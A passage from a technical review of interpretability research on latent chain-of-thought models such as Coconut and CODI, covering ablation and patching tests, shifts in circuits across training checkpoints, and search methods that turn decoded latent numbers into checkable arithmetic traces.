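On arithmetic, each single thought had a small effect, but copying all the thoughts together restored the answer better than anything else in Coconut and CODI. The thoughts overrode the numbers in the visible problem, which were still those of the second question. This is good evidence that the thoughts in these models contain the working for a particular problem. The result is less general for Coconut, because in the Llama versions copying all the thoughts led to strong recovery only in CODI and had a negligible effect in Coconut.

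The zero on ProsQA does not rule out every effect of the thoughts, because the patched run still contains the second question, with its own people and facts. If a thought only helped the model choose between categories named in the first question, those categories would be absent from the second, and the test would miss the effect. Aswal and colleagues found small effects on ProsQA when they copied the outputs of attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. Together with the removal and averaging tests, this suggests that the thoughts have some influence on the computation but almost none on which answer the model chooses.

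### Pushing a thought where the answer is sensitive

Thoughts that don't affect the answer may be disconnected from it, or they may be connected but have values that make no difference. To tell these apart, Aswal and colleagues looked for the directions in a thought that affect the answer most. For question $i$, the gradient $g_i$ of the loss with respect to a thought $h_i$ gives the direction in which a small change to the thought alters the loss fastest. The researchers collected these gradients over many questions and used singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors. They kept as many directions as they needed to account for 95 per cent of the gradients' total squared size. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $B$, the intervention is

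$$h_i' = h_i + (\alpha - 1)\,BB^{\top}h_i$$

The product $BB^{\top}h_i$ is the part of the thought that lies along the sensitive directions, and $\alpha$ rescales it. If a thought is (3, 4) and its only sensitive direction is the first coordinate, $\alpha = 0$ gives (0, 4) and $\alpha = 10$ gives (30, 4). As a control, the researchers rescaled the thought along the same number of random directions.

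For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the sensitive part covered only about 12 of the thought's 768 dimensions on ProsQA and about 127 on GSM8k. Deleting this part on ProsQA left accuracy unchanged, but strongly amplifying it changed Coconut's answers much more often than amplifying random directions did. On arithmetic, deleting the sensitive part reduced accuracy in every model, while deleting random directions had no effect. Amplification was less informative there because amplifying sensitive directions and amplifying random ones changed the answers about equally often.

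Aswal and colleagues conclude that models use their thoughts to varying degrees, and that classing thoughts as "used" or "unused" is too crude. Their experiment shows that Coconut's ProsQA thoughts are connected to the answer through a few directions and could change it, but not that they normally do. The researchers chose these directions because the loss is sensitive to them, then multiplied the thought's component along them by a factor $\alpha$ of up to 100, far beyond the values the model produces. In the Llama model without feedback, the answers did not change until $\alpha$ reached 100, when they changed abruptly, and the researchers suspect an artefact of the unnatural state. Deleting the sensitive part is a more relevant test of the thoughts' influence at normal strength, and on ProsQA it changed nothing.

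The way thoughts change from one step to the next also fits this reading. A breadth-first search must add new nodes at every step, but on ProsQA the thoughts of the GPT-2 version of Coconut barely changed after the first one. Copying the previous thought predicted the next about as well as any fitted rule. On arithmetic, copying failed and a small neural network predicted the next thought best.

### Uneven steps and long-range influence

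When a model does depend on its latent thoughts, some matter more than others. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced one thought at a time with a vector of zeros, let the model compute the later thoughts from there and counted how often its answer changed. They tested Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen3-4B. On GSM8k, zeroing a single thought changed 10 to 20 per cent of answers, and sometimes more, in several models. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the figure was mostly below 10 per cent. Several models were most sensitive to a thought in the middle of the sequence. Larger models changed their answers less often, but their sensitivity still varied by position.

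To see how an edit spreads, Li and colleagues zeroed thought $t$ and then ended the latent phase at a later thought $s$. They measured how far the edit had shifted the model's probabilities for the tokens of the correct answer:

$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p^{(s)}_{\mathrm{normal}} \,\|\, p^{(s)}_{t\ \mathrm{zeroed}}\right)\right], \qquad t < s$$

In models that write out their reasoning, each step usually affected the next one most, so the steps formed something close to a chain. In latent models, many of the strongest effects were on thoughts further ahead. Zeroing an early thought in Coconut often changed the readout at the last thought more than the readouts in between. CODI had fewer of these strong effects on the last thought, and its pattern varied more from model to model.

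The measurement cannot establish a direct route from thought 1 to thought 6, although Li and colleagues describe the result as non-local routing. After the edit, the model recomputes every later thought, so $W_{1,6}$ includes any effect that travels from thought 1 through thoughts 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose each of those thoughts stores part of a sum, and the answer appears only at thought 6. Zeroing thought 1 would then barely change the early readouts of the answer but strongly change the last one, even if the model worked strictly in sequence. To isolate a direct route, an experimenter could zero thought 1 while holding thoughts 2 to 5 at their original values.

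The same study also looked for competing answers. It used yes-or-no questions for which repeated random runs of a model had produced both answers, and scored each thought by the smaller of the two probabilities:

$$SS(t) = \min\left(p_{\mathrm{yes}}(t),\, p_{\mathrm{no}}(t)\right)$$

A 90/10 split between the two answers scores 0.10 and a 55/45 split scores 0.45. When Li and colleagues scored the answers in a fixed answer template, one was far ahead from the first thoughts onwards. When they read the thoughts in a separate prompt, both answers kept considerable support until the last thought. They infer that a model's output can favour one answer early while its thoughts still hold the alternative. This is possible, but the two readouts disagree about the same states, and no intervention showed which one reflects what the model uses. Support for two answers is also weaker evidence of parallel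 reasoning than finding the two chains of steps that lead to them.

### When another thought helps or undoes an answer

Latent reasoning models usually run a fixed number of thoughts, on the assumption that more computation can only help. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* that later thoughts sometimes change a correct answer to a wrong one.

The analysis began with the ProsQA model that the team behind the two-layer construction had trained from scratch. In early thoughts, new nodes at increasing depth in the graph kept gaining probability. Around the middle, fewer new nodes appeared and the answer candidates began to dominate. In the last thoughts, the model mainly shifted probability between existing candidates. These late shifts corrected some answers and made others wrong, with little net gain.

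In one of their experiments on superposition of paths, the researchers converted a thought from the early phase to its single most likely token, added that token to the context and let the latent computation continue. The model then took markedly longer to reach the right answer, while a random change of about the same size to the thought had little effect. We would expect this if the model was using the other nodes in the thought, and the evidence comes from intervening on the model rather than reading its probabilities. The random change is a weak control, though, because most directions in a large vector have nothing to do with any node. Replacing the thought with an equal mix of the wrong nodes would be a stricter test.

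The rest of the study concerns arithmetic in fine-tuned models. Let $G_t$ be a model's expected accuracy on a problem if it stops after thought $t$. The remaining progress after $t$ of $K$ thoughts is the best accuracy available anywhere in the run minus the best so far:

$$\Omega_t = \max(G_1, \dots, G_K) - \max(G_1, \dots, G_t)$$

If the six values of $G$ are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, then $\Omega_3$ is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 and $\Omega_5$ is 0. The sixth thought lowers accuracy from 0.8 to 0.4, so a fixed run of six thoughts ends with half the accuracy it had after five.

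For the GPT-2 version of CODI, accuracy on GSM8k rose from 36.6 per cent with four thoughts to 41.2 with five and 42.1 with six. On SVAMP, another set of school problems, accuracy was 41.5, 41.0 and 41.0 per cent, so the extra thoughts did not help. Chen and colleagues trained a small predictor to estimate $\Omega_t$ from the thoughts so far, and used the estimate to adjust the number of further thoughts. Across six models and three sets of problems, this reduced the number of thoughts by 11 to 29 per cent and raised accuracy by 0 to 7.2 points, though all but two of the gains were 2.3 points or less.

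A rule that always stopped at the best point for each problem would have reached 47.0 per cent on GSM8k, compared with 41.1 for the predictor at the same average number of thoughts. That gap overstates how much good reasoning the later thoughts destroy, because even if a model switched between answers at random, a rule with access to the right answer could stop when the model happened to be correct. The predictor has no such access, so its smaller gains are better evidence that some later thoughts do harm.

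### Is the latent trajectory itself the causal path?

A different kind of model might seem to settle the matter by design. A looped language model sends its hidden states through the same stack of layers several times before it outputs a token. Ouro, a family of such models, normally uses four loops. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, argue that its reasoning is faithful because each loop works on the states from the previous one:

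$$h^{(1)} \to h^{(2)} \to h^{(3)} \to h^{(4)} \to \text{answer}$$

In their view, this trajectory is the causal path to the answer, and any text decoded from a state along it faithfully describes what the model represents at that point.

In Coconut, the answer position can attend directly to the question, so the answer may not depend on the latent thoughts. In a looped model, each loop receives only the states from the previous loop, so everything that reaches the answer must pass through those states. But this is true of the states at all positions taken together, and it is equally true of the residual stream between any two layers of an ordinary transformer. It doesn't show that any particular content of a state, such as a word decoded from it, helped produce the answer.

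Zhu, Wang and colleagues define a faithful process as one in which altering an intermediate state changes the prediction accordingly. They write that they cannot manipulate the latent process, so they instead observe whether the model's answer changes between loops. They asked Ouro whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs from Quora meant the same thing and recorded its answer after each loop. The answers after the second loop matched those after the third on 551 pairs and those after the fourth on only 361. Probes on the final states of one loop could not reliably predict the answer after the next. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, by contrast, a probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the model had written its reasoning.

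These results show that the later loops affect the answer, but not that the changes come from reasoning about the questions. The 36.1 per cent agreement is well below the roughly 50 per cent expected from random guessing between two answers, but a general shift towards "different" could account for it. For example, a model that answered "same" to every pair after two loops and "different" to 639 of them after four would produce exactly this figure.

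Their synthetic tasks give better evidence that the loops are useful. On arithmetic expressions with 24 operations, a three-layer model that ran its layers four times scored 92.2 per cent, compared with 11.0 per cent for one that ran them once. However, we can't tell from the scores what each loop computed.

Because the states between loops are ordinary vectors, the interventions that researchers have used on Coconut and CODI should work on them too. Another synthetic task uses questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?", where the instructor is B. An experimenter could find the part of the state that represents B after an early loop and replace it with the part that represents another person, E. If the model was using B to reach the answer, it should now name E's teacher. Replacing the whole state wouldn't test this, because it would copy in the entire question that the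 new state came from.

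## Following a path across training checkpoints

A trace describes a network with one particular set of weights, but training keeps changing the weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. Suppose a model at one checkpoint completes the Valencia prompt by going from Valencia to Spain to Madrid. By the next checkpoint, it may have learned a direct link from Valencia to Madrid, so that the country no longer affects the answer. Or it may still look up the country but with different attention heads, so an edit at the old location has no effect. The model outputs "Madrid" throughout, so measuring its accuracy would not detect either change.

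The ablation tests on Coconut and CODI mostly used finished models. They showed that Coconut's thoughts barely affect its ProsQA answers, but not whether this was true from the start of training. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) followed both methods through training to find out.

### Editing the graph to change the answer

The researchers trained GPT-2 on ProsQA in four ways: with Coconut, with CODI, with written reasoning and on answers alone. They also trained Llama 3.2 1B with Coconut and CODI. They tested the saved checkpoints on pairs of questions that differ in one sentence. In the question about Tom, for example, the path to the right answer ends with "Every brimpus is a lempus". If that sentence becomes "Every brimpus is a scrompus", the right answer changes from lempus to scrompus.

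A search program confirmed that each edit made the original answer unreachable and the other candidate reachable. The researchers first tried redirecting the last link on the solution path. If that failed, they tried other links that every path to the answer had to use. This gave 405 pairs from 500 test questions. The other 95 questions had alternative paths that no single edit could cut.

Let $A$ be the right answer to the original question $x$, $B$ the right answer to the edited question $x'$, and $\hat y$ the model's answer. Contrast consistency (CC) is the share of pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly:

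$$\mathrm{CC} = \Pr\left(\hat y(x) = A \ \text{and}\ \hat y(x') = B\right)$$

Counterfactual responsiveness (CFR) considers only the pairs whose original question the model got right, and measures how often it switches to the new answer:

$$\mathrm{CFR} = \Pr\left(\hat y(x') = B \mid \hat y(x) = A\right) = \frac{\mathrm{CC}}{\mathrm{accuracy}}$$

Here accuracy means accuracy on the original questions. The following invented results cover ten pairs at two checkpoints.

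| Answer to original | Answer to edited | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 6 | 3 |
| A | A | 2 | 6 |
| B | B | 1 | 1 |
| B | A | 1 | 0 |

Between the earlier checkpoint and the later one, the model gets better at ordinary questions but worse at following a change to the graph. Accuracy rises from 80 per cent (8/10) to 90 per cent, while contrast consistency falls from 60 per cent (6/10) to 30 per cent and responsiveness falls from 75 per cent (6/8) to 33 per cent (3/9).

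### Accuracy rises while responsiveness falls

The GPT-2 version of Coconut showed this pattern during stages 2 and 3 of training. Its accuracy on the 405 original questions rose from 72.8 to 90.6 per cent, while its responsiveness fell from 69.5 to 28.3 per cent. Its accuracy on the edited questions also fell, from 60.7 to 27.9 per cent, so the drop in responsiveness doesn't come merely from counting a different set of pairs.

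The table shows the same model by epoch (one pass through the training data). The responsiveness figures are calculated from the counts that Jin and colleagues report.

| Epoch | Written steps replaced | Accuracy | Switched to B | Kept A | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 53.8% | 172 | 16 | 78.9% |
| 10 | 1 | 67.9% | 198 | 42 | 72.0% |
| 15 | 2 | 79.5% | 220 | 41 | 68.3% |
| 16 | 3 | 83.7% | 128 | 157 | 37.8% |
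| 17 | 3 | 88.1% | 75 | 259 | 21.0% |
| 20 | 3 | 90.6% | 104 | 240 | 28.3% |
| 48 | 6 | 96.5% | 65 | 326 | 16.6% |

Most of the drop came in the first two epochs of stage 3. Two more training runs with different random seeds had the same sharp drop at that point. In the Llama version of Coconut, responsiveness fell by 42.3 percentage points over stages 2 and 3.

At the checkpoints with the best validation accuracy, responsiveness in GPT-2 was 16.6 per cent for Coconut, 3.8 per cent for CODI and 72.5 per cent for written reasoning. Coconut and CODI both scored low, but only the earlier checkpoints show that Coconut had lost an ability that CODI never had. CODI's responsiveness stayed below 1 per cent for the first 18 epochs.

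The model trained on answers alone got 80.2 per cent of the original questions right, but it switched to the correct answer after the edit on only 0.3 per cent of those. Ordinary ProsQA questions therefore seem to contain cues that point to the right answer without the deciding link, and those cues survive the edit. Coconut may have learned to rely on similar cues instead.

Another possibility is that any edit confuses the model. Jin and colleagues tested this on 345 questions with a different edit that left the right answer unchanged. At epoch 48, Coconut answered 96.8 per cent of these correctly, compared with 20.9 per cent when the edit changed the answer. This rules out general confusion, but a model that ignored every edit would also do well on the questions whose answers stayed the same. Coconut might still follow paths in ordinary questions and fail to generalise to the edited graphs,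 although ProsQA's generating procedure could have produced all of them.

### Why a correct switch is not enough

A model that follows the required path has to change its answer when an edit makes the path lead somewhere else. But changing its answer doesn't prove that the model followed the path. Every edit gives the new answer an extra incoming link, and 335 of the 405 edits also remove one from the original answer. A model that picked the candidate with more incoming links would therefore sometimes switch correctly without following any links from Tom.

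Responsiveness also doesn't show where in the model the path is. A model could follow it while reading the question, or in the steps it still writes out, and make no use of its latent thoughts. To measure their influence, Jin and colleagues replaced all the thoughts with random noise of the same length and recorded the output change rate:

$$\mathrm{OCR} = \Pr\left(\hat y^{\mathrm{patched}}(x) \neq \hat y^{\mathrm{clean}}(x)\right)$$

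In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, noise changed 13.9 per cent of answers at epoch 6, 6.5 per cent at epoch 15, 3.8 per cent at epoch 20 and none at epoch 48. The researchers see this decline as the internal counterpart of the loss of responsiveness. In the Llama version, the two measures correlated at 0.89 across ten checkpoints.

The link is weaker than that correlation suggests, since any two quantities that fall during training will correlate. Between epochs 15 and 16, when responsiveness in GPT-2 dropped by 31 points, the output change rate fell only from 6.5 to 6.2 per cent. On 68 pairs where the model stopped following the edit at epoch 16, noise affected its predictions for the edited questions less at epoch 16 than at epoch 15. But the effect also shrank on 41 pairs where the model followed the edit at both epoch 15 and epoch 48.

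The researchers got clearer evidence by swapping all the latent thoughts between the original and edited versions of each question at epochs 15, 16 and 48. This changed 2 of 2,430 answers. At epoch 15 the model still followed most of the edits, so it was probably getting the information it needed from the question and its remaining written steps. The high responsiveness early in training is therefore poor evidence that Coconut's thoughts ever contained the path.

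The result also depends on what replaces the thoughts. In the final Llama version of CODI, replacing them with zeros changed 36.9 per cent of answers, while replacing them with average thoughts changed 0.4 per cent. Zeros may disrupt the model simply because they are unlike its normal states.

### Opposite trends on the same arithmetic

Latent thoughts can gain or lose influence during training, depending on the task format. Jin and colleagues trained one Coconut model to produce the numerical answers to GSM8k problems and another to choose between the right number and a wrong one. Between the first and last latent checkpoints, the share of answers that changed when noise was applied to the latent thoughts rose from 64.1 to 87.4 per cent for the open-ended version and fell from 31.6 to 10.1 per cent for multiple choice. Substituting thoughts from another question produced the same two trends.

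The levels are hard to compare because a disturbed calculation can end in any number, while a disturbed choice has only one alternative. This difference doesn't explain why the trends go in opposite directions. One plausible reason is that the options let a model recognise a likely answer without working it out. But the models also started from different weights, and the wrong options may contain their own cues, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

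Coconut was more accurate than written reasoning only on the multiple-choice version, where its thoughts had less and less effect. It scored 86.8 per cent on that version, against 82.8 for written reasoning, and 35.6 per cent on the open-ended version, against 44.6.

### Delaying and reducing the loss

Coconut's responsiveness fell when a third thought replaced a third written step, but by then the model had also trained for longer. To separate these two possible causes, Jin and colleagues kept a copy of the model in stage 2 for six extra epochs. Its responsiveness stayed between 64 and 69 per cent during those epochs, then fell from 65 to 44 per cent in the first epoch of stage 3. The drop therefore follows the change of stage rather than the amount of training. It was largest for questions with three-step solutions, which have no written steps left at that stage.

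When a thought replaces a step, the model also loses the training target that the step provided. The researchers restored a target by teaching each thought to predict the first token of the concept that the missing step would have reached. For the question about Tom, the three thoughts would have to predict the beginnings of "terpus", "brimpus" and "lempus". If $T$ is the set of remaining text tokens, $h_j$ the hidden state fed back as thought $j$, $c_j$ its target token and $m$ the number of replaced steps, the loss is

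$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|T| + m}\left[\sum_{t \in T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(c_j \mid h_j)\right]$$

Ordinary Coconut training, started from the epoch 5 checkpoint and run on a shortened schedule, ended with a responsiveness of 10.1 per cent and an accuracy of 89.6 per cent. Adding the extra targets raised responsiveness to 29.6 per cent and accuracy to 95.6 per cent, but responsiveness was still far below the 72.5 per cent of written reasoning.

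Another change was to mix in examples from earlier stages, so that the model kept training with some steps written out. This didn't help when all the reasoning was latent. When the model used only two latent thoughts and wrote the later steps, responsiveness was 53.2 per cent, compared with 10.1 per cent without the mixed examples, though accuracy was lower. Again, the model seems to follow the path in the written steps.

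Jin and colleagues report responsiveness and accuracy for these runs, but not the effect of replacing the thoughts. A target can make a thought easier to read without making the answer depend on it, so the improvement might come from better processing of the question.

### Circuits that move during pretraining

Researchers have asked a similar question about ordinary language models by following circuits. A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads and MLP neurons, that together account for how a model performs a task. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues traced circuits for four tasks through the pretraining of the Pythia models. They found that the algorithm for a task stayed the same even when the components carrying it out changed.

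Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at one of those tasks, making a verb agree with its subject, in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. The model should prefer "is" to "are" after "The key to the cabinet", and "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Pythia-1B got 99.0 per cent of such pairs right by step 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, but 94.8 per cent at the end.

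To test a candidate circuit $C$, the researchers measured the gap $G$, the log-probability of the verb that suits the first sentence minus that of the other verb. Let $G_b$ be the gap on the first sentence and $G_s$ the gap on the second. They replaced the activations of $C$ on the first sentence either with averages or with their values from the second:

$$\mathrm{necessity} = \frac{G_b - G_{C \leftarrow \mathrm{average}}}{G_b}, \qquad \mathrm{sufficiency} = \frac{G_b - G_{C \leftarrow s}}{G_b - G_s}$$

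In the final model, a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head accounted for most of the gap. Replacing the circuit's values with their averages reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so the circuit is 78 per cent necessary. Copying in its values from the second sentence, where the gap is −3.48, moved the gap from 3.48 to −2.29. This is a shift of 5.77 out of a possible 6.96, so the circuit is 83 per cent sufficient.

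The model had not always used that head. At step 2,000, two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number to the verb. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. The neurons at the subject changed less. All 21 of the main ones at step 18,000 were already in a larger set at step 8,000, and 18 were still there at the end, but most now passed their information to the new head. In ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M, no model had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end. A trace that names the head would no longer be correct after this change, though the more general description "the model copies the subject's number to the verb" would still hold.

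A count of components can hide such changes. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed a model in which the number of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, grew from 20 at step 1,000 to between 33 and 43 from step 5,000 onwards. Although the count was fairly stable from step 5,000, the heads counted may not have been the same ones at each checkpoint.

Neurons were much less stable in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model that writes computer code. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 elements of Python, such as the `for` loop, through training and identified the 5 per cent of neurons that responded most to each. For 16 of the elements, the grammar fixes or narrows what can come next at certain points, so Wilam also measured how well the model predicted it. Those predictions stopped improving within the first 4 per cent of training, but the set of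 neurons for each of the 169 elements was still changing at the last checkpoint.

At the end of training, removing the current neurons raised the model's loss by 0.40 more than removing a random set of the same size. Wilam could not distinguish the effect of removing the set from 4 per cent of the way through training from that of removing a random set. Only 14 per cent of those earlier neurons were still in the current set. A linear probe could identify the Python elements with over 99 per cent accuracy at each of the three trained checkpoints where Wilam ran it. Information can therefore stay equally decodable while most of the neurons that the model depends on are replaced.

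The two studies of neurons are compatible. Yao and colleagues selected a few dozen neurons by their effect on one task, while Wilam selected sets of 7,373 neurons by how strongly they responded. A small group of neurons could persist across checkpoints within a much larger set whose membership keeps changing.

Some changes appear late in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". The circuit for this task was 50 to 70 per cent necessary from early in training until the end of the main phase. After a short final phase on selected data, that figure fell to between 9 and 13 per cent. The model may have developed backup routes, or the method may have become worse at finding the relevant components.

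### What fine-tuning keeps

Early studies of fine-tuning used tasks that the models could already do, and found that training mainly added components to existing circuits. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used mathematical tasks that the models initially did badly. Most of the components stayed, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. The early layers hardly changed, and new components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers.

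Attention also seems to change more than the MLPs. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed circuits through the fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B and found this even for tasks the models had already mastered. They then tested whether a circuit found before fine-tuning could guide it. They allowed only 800 components to change, either those in the arithmetic circuit or a random selection. The circuit was hardly better than the random selection. A circuit taken from a model after fine-tuning was a much better guide, which suggests that the original circuit failed because it was out of date. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tries to predict the later circuit from the earlier weights, and reports more overlap with the fine-tuned Mistral-7B's circuit than methods that use the current circuit.

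Reasoning models, which learn to write long solutions before answering, also keep much of the original model's circuitry. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared a small Qwen model with a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The trained version's circuits kept about two-thirds of the attention heads in the original circuits and all of the MLPs, and gained many new heads.

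Evidence that the new heads help is mixed. Disabling some of them in the 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the 2025 AIME problems from 26.6 to 16.6 per cent, and on the 2024 problems from 30.0 to 26.6. Each set has only 30 problems, so the model solved about three fewer from 2025 and one fewer from 2024. In the 7-billion-parameter version, disabling new heads raised the 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent. A head can therefore appear in a circuit after training without improving the model's answers.

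### What reinforcement learning keeps

Fine-tuning usually teaches a model to imitate worked examples, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers that it generates itself. In the circuits that Park and colleagues tracked, new heads accumulated during fine-tuning and mostly stayed. During reinforcement learning, heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell, and only a few new ones remained at the end.

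*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in Qwen2.5-3B trained on science questions. After two epochs, the circuit still contained 59.0 per cent of its original heads with imitation and 72.5 per cent with reinforcement learning. Much of this overlap could be chance, because the original circuit included 297 of the model's 576 heads. The circuits after training had about 265 and 296 heads, and random sets of those sizes would contain about 46 and 51 per cent of the original heads. The difference between the methods remains after allowing for this. The study covers only one model, and its reinforcement learning started from the model already trained by imitation.

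If reinforcement learning preserves most of a circuit, it may improve answers by making better use of reasoning steps the model already has. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) looked for changes in those steps at 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. Bangera and Gupta planted mistakes in solutions to GSM8k problems and trained probes to detect the mistakes from the model's hidden states. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the model's accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent. Another probe distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93 at the answer token, but could barely do so at the reasoning steps.

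This shows that information about mistakes was about equally available at every checkpoint, but the components that the model uses could still have changed, as Wilam's results show. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, report that reinforcement learning neither added nor removed information about the game in the hidden states of a small Qwen model that played tic-tac-toe. In the middle layers, however, the stage of the game became much more prominent and whose turn it was became less prominent. Strategic situations, such as the need to block an opponent, stayed weakly represented even as the model's play improved.

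*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a stable core of features that reinforcement learning amplified, and 13 features linked to reasoning that were hardly active at the early checkpoints. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) compared several models before and after reinforcement learning, and found that activity along their internal connections was stronger and more varied afterward. Neither finding establishes that the model follows a new reasoning path, because a feature can become active, or a connection stronger, without changing the steps that lead to the answer.

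Patching between checkpoints can test more directly whether an old route carries a new behaviour. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) did this with models given an empty reasoning section when they are meant to answer immediately. In each original model, only five to seven heads paid substantial attention to that section. Blocking attention to the section in the 5 per cent of heads that attended to it most had much of the effect of deleting it, while doing the same in an equal number of random heads had almost none. The researchers then patched single heads between the original models and the versions trained with reinforcement learning. The heads with the largest effects were again those that attended strongly to the empty section. This means that much of the change in behaviour passed through a route that existed before the training.

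## Turning hidden steps into a written trace and checking it

To tell whether a reasoning path has changed between checkpoints, a researcher first needs the path as a list of steps. Each step has operands, which are the numbers it starts from, and a place in the chain, so a single decoded number, such as a 30 in one of CODI's latent thoughts, is not enough to identify a step. Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote two search programs that assemble decoded numbers into whole solutions, only one of which needs a correct solution to search for. They ran both on GSM8k only, because their early-stopping test had shown that the models' answers on ProsQA hardly depend on their latent thoughts.

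### Searching backwards from the answer

The backtracking search takes a known solution and looks for its numbers in the thoughts. At each latent position, the researchers apply the output layer to the final hidden state and keep the ten highest-scoring tokens. The search then runs as follows:

1. Draw the solution as a graph, with an arrow from each operand to the result it helps to produce.
2. Check that the final answer is among the ten tokens at the answer position. If it isn't, the search fails.
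3. Start a list of numbers to find, beginning with the operands of the last step.
4. Move back through the latent positions, checking the ten tokens at each one against the list.
5. When a number turns up, record where. If an earlier step produced that number, replace it on the list with that step's operands.
6. The search succeeds once it has located the whole graph, down to the numbers that no step produced.

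In one GSM8k problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 minutes to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. She spends 10 × 3 = 30 minutes on crosswords and 5 × 8 = 40 minutes on sudokus, for a total of 30 + 40 = 70 minutes. The table shows where these numbers appear in the GPT-2 version of Coconut. Readouts 0 to 5 are the six thoughts, and readout 6 is the last state before the model starts its answer.

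| Readout | Decoded numbers, with rank | Role in the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 (2nd), 10 (3rd) | Operands of 10 × 3 |
| 1 | 30 (1st) | Result of 10 × 3 |
| 3 | 5 (2nd), 8 (3rd) | Operands of 5 × 8 |
| 4 | 40 (1st) | Result of 5 × 8 |
| 5 | 30 (2nd) | Operand of the last sum |
| 6 | 70 (1st) | Answer |

Working back from 70, the search looks for 30 and 40. It can place 40 at readout 4, with 5 and 8 just before it, and 30 after 10 and 3, which appear at readout 0. The graph shows the two multiplications as separate branches that join at 70, but the readouts suggest that the model did them one after the other. The branches also don't compete with each other, so a branching trace is not evidence for superposition of paths.

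### How often the search succeeds

For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the search found the dataset's solution for 54 per cent of the questions the model answered correctly. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65 per cent, and letting the search take operands from the question raised it to 93 per cent. The other three models (the Llama version of Coconut and both versions of CODI) mostly encode results but not operands. For them, the search succeeded on 65 to 71 per cent of correctly answered questions when it could take operands from the question, and on 8 to 17 per cent when it could not.

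The headline range of 65 to 93 per cent thus depends on the more generous rule, under which the search usually has to decode only the intermediate results. A two-step problem has only one intermediate result, and a one-step problem has none, so the search succeeds automatically on a one-step problem if the model's answer is right and the operands are in the question. The success rate also fell as solutions grew from two steps to five, from 99 to 38 per cent for the GPT-2 version of Coconut and from 85 to 20 per cent for the GPT-2 version of CODI.

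As a chance baseline, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even with five tries per question, the search found one only 2 to 8 per cent of the time, so ten tokens per position are evidently too few to spell out an arbitrary solution. But a solution to another problem rarely uses the numbers in the question, which makes this baseline easy to beat. A stricter control would use wrong solutions built from the question's numbers.

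The search can also miss a solution that the model did use. In a puzzle about crabs, the dataset's solution calculates 36 + 40 = 76 and then 76 + 46 = 122. Coconut's readouts contain 36, 46 and 122 but not 76, probably because the model added all three numbers at once. The search also takes operations, such as the "×" in 10 × 3, from the known solution without checking them, because the models rarely encode operations in a readable form.

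When the models answered wrongly, the search still found a correct solution 24 to 36 per cent of the time. In one question, Bailey received $5 a week for 8 weeks and ended with $100, and the model had to work out how much she had at the start. The correct steps are 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut answered 140, which is 100 + 40. Its readouts contained both correct results, 40 and 60, but at the answer position 60 ranked sixth and 140 ranked first.

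### Finding a trace without a known solution

Someone monitoring a model usually has no correct solution to look for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, therefore uses the readouts to propose steps and tests them by editing the question.

At each readout, the program takes the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a step. It then lists every way to produce that number by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two or three operands. The operands can come from the question, the results of earlier steps or the numbers decoded at an earlier position. The program tests each of these candidate steps three times. In each test, it changes one of the step's operands in the question, calculates what the result should become and checks whether the top number at the same readout changes to match.

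One question says that Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and the total given out is ten times their combined count, so the total is 390. In the Llama version of CODI, the top number at readout 2 is 17. This could come from 22 − 5, which is Izzy's medal count, or from 5 + 22 − 10, which has no meaning in the story. Editing the question distinguishes between these two explanations.

| Edit | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Decoded |
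|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

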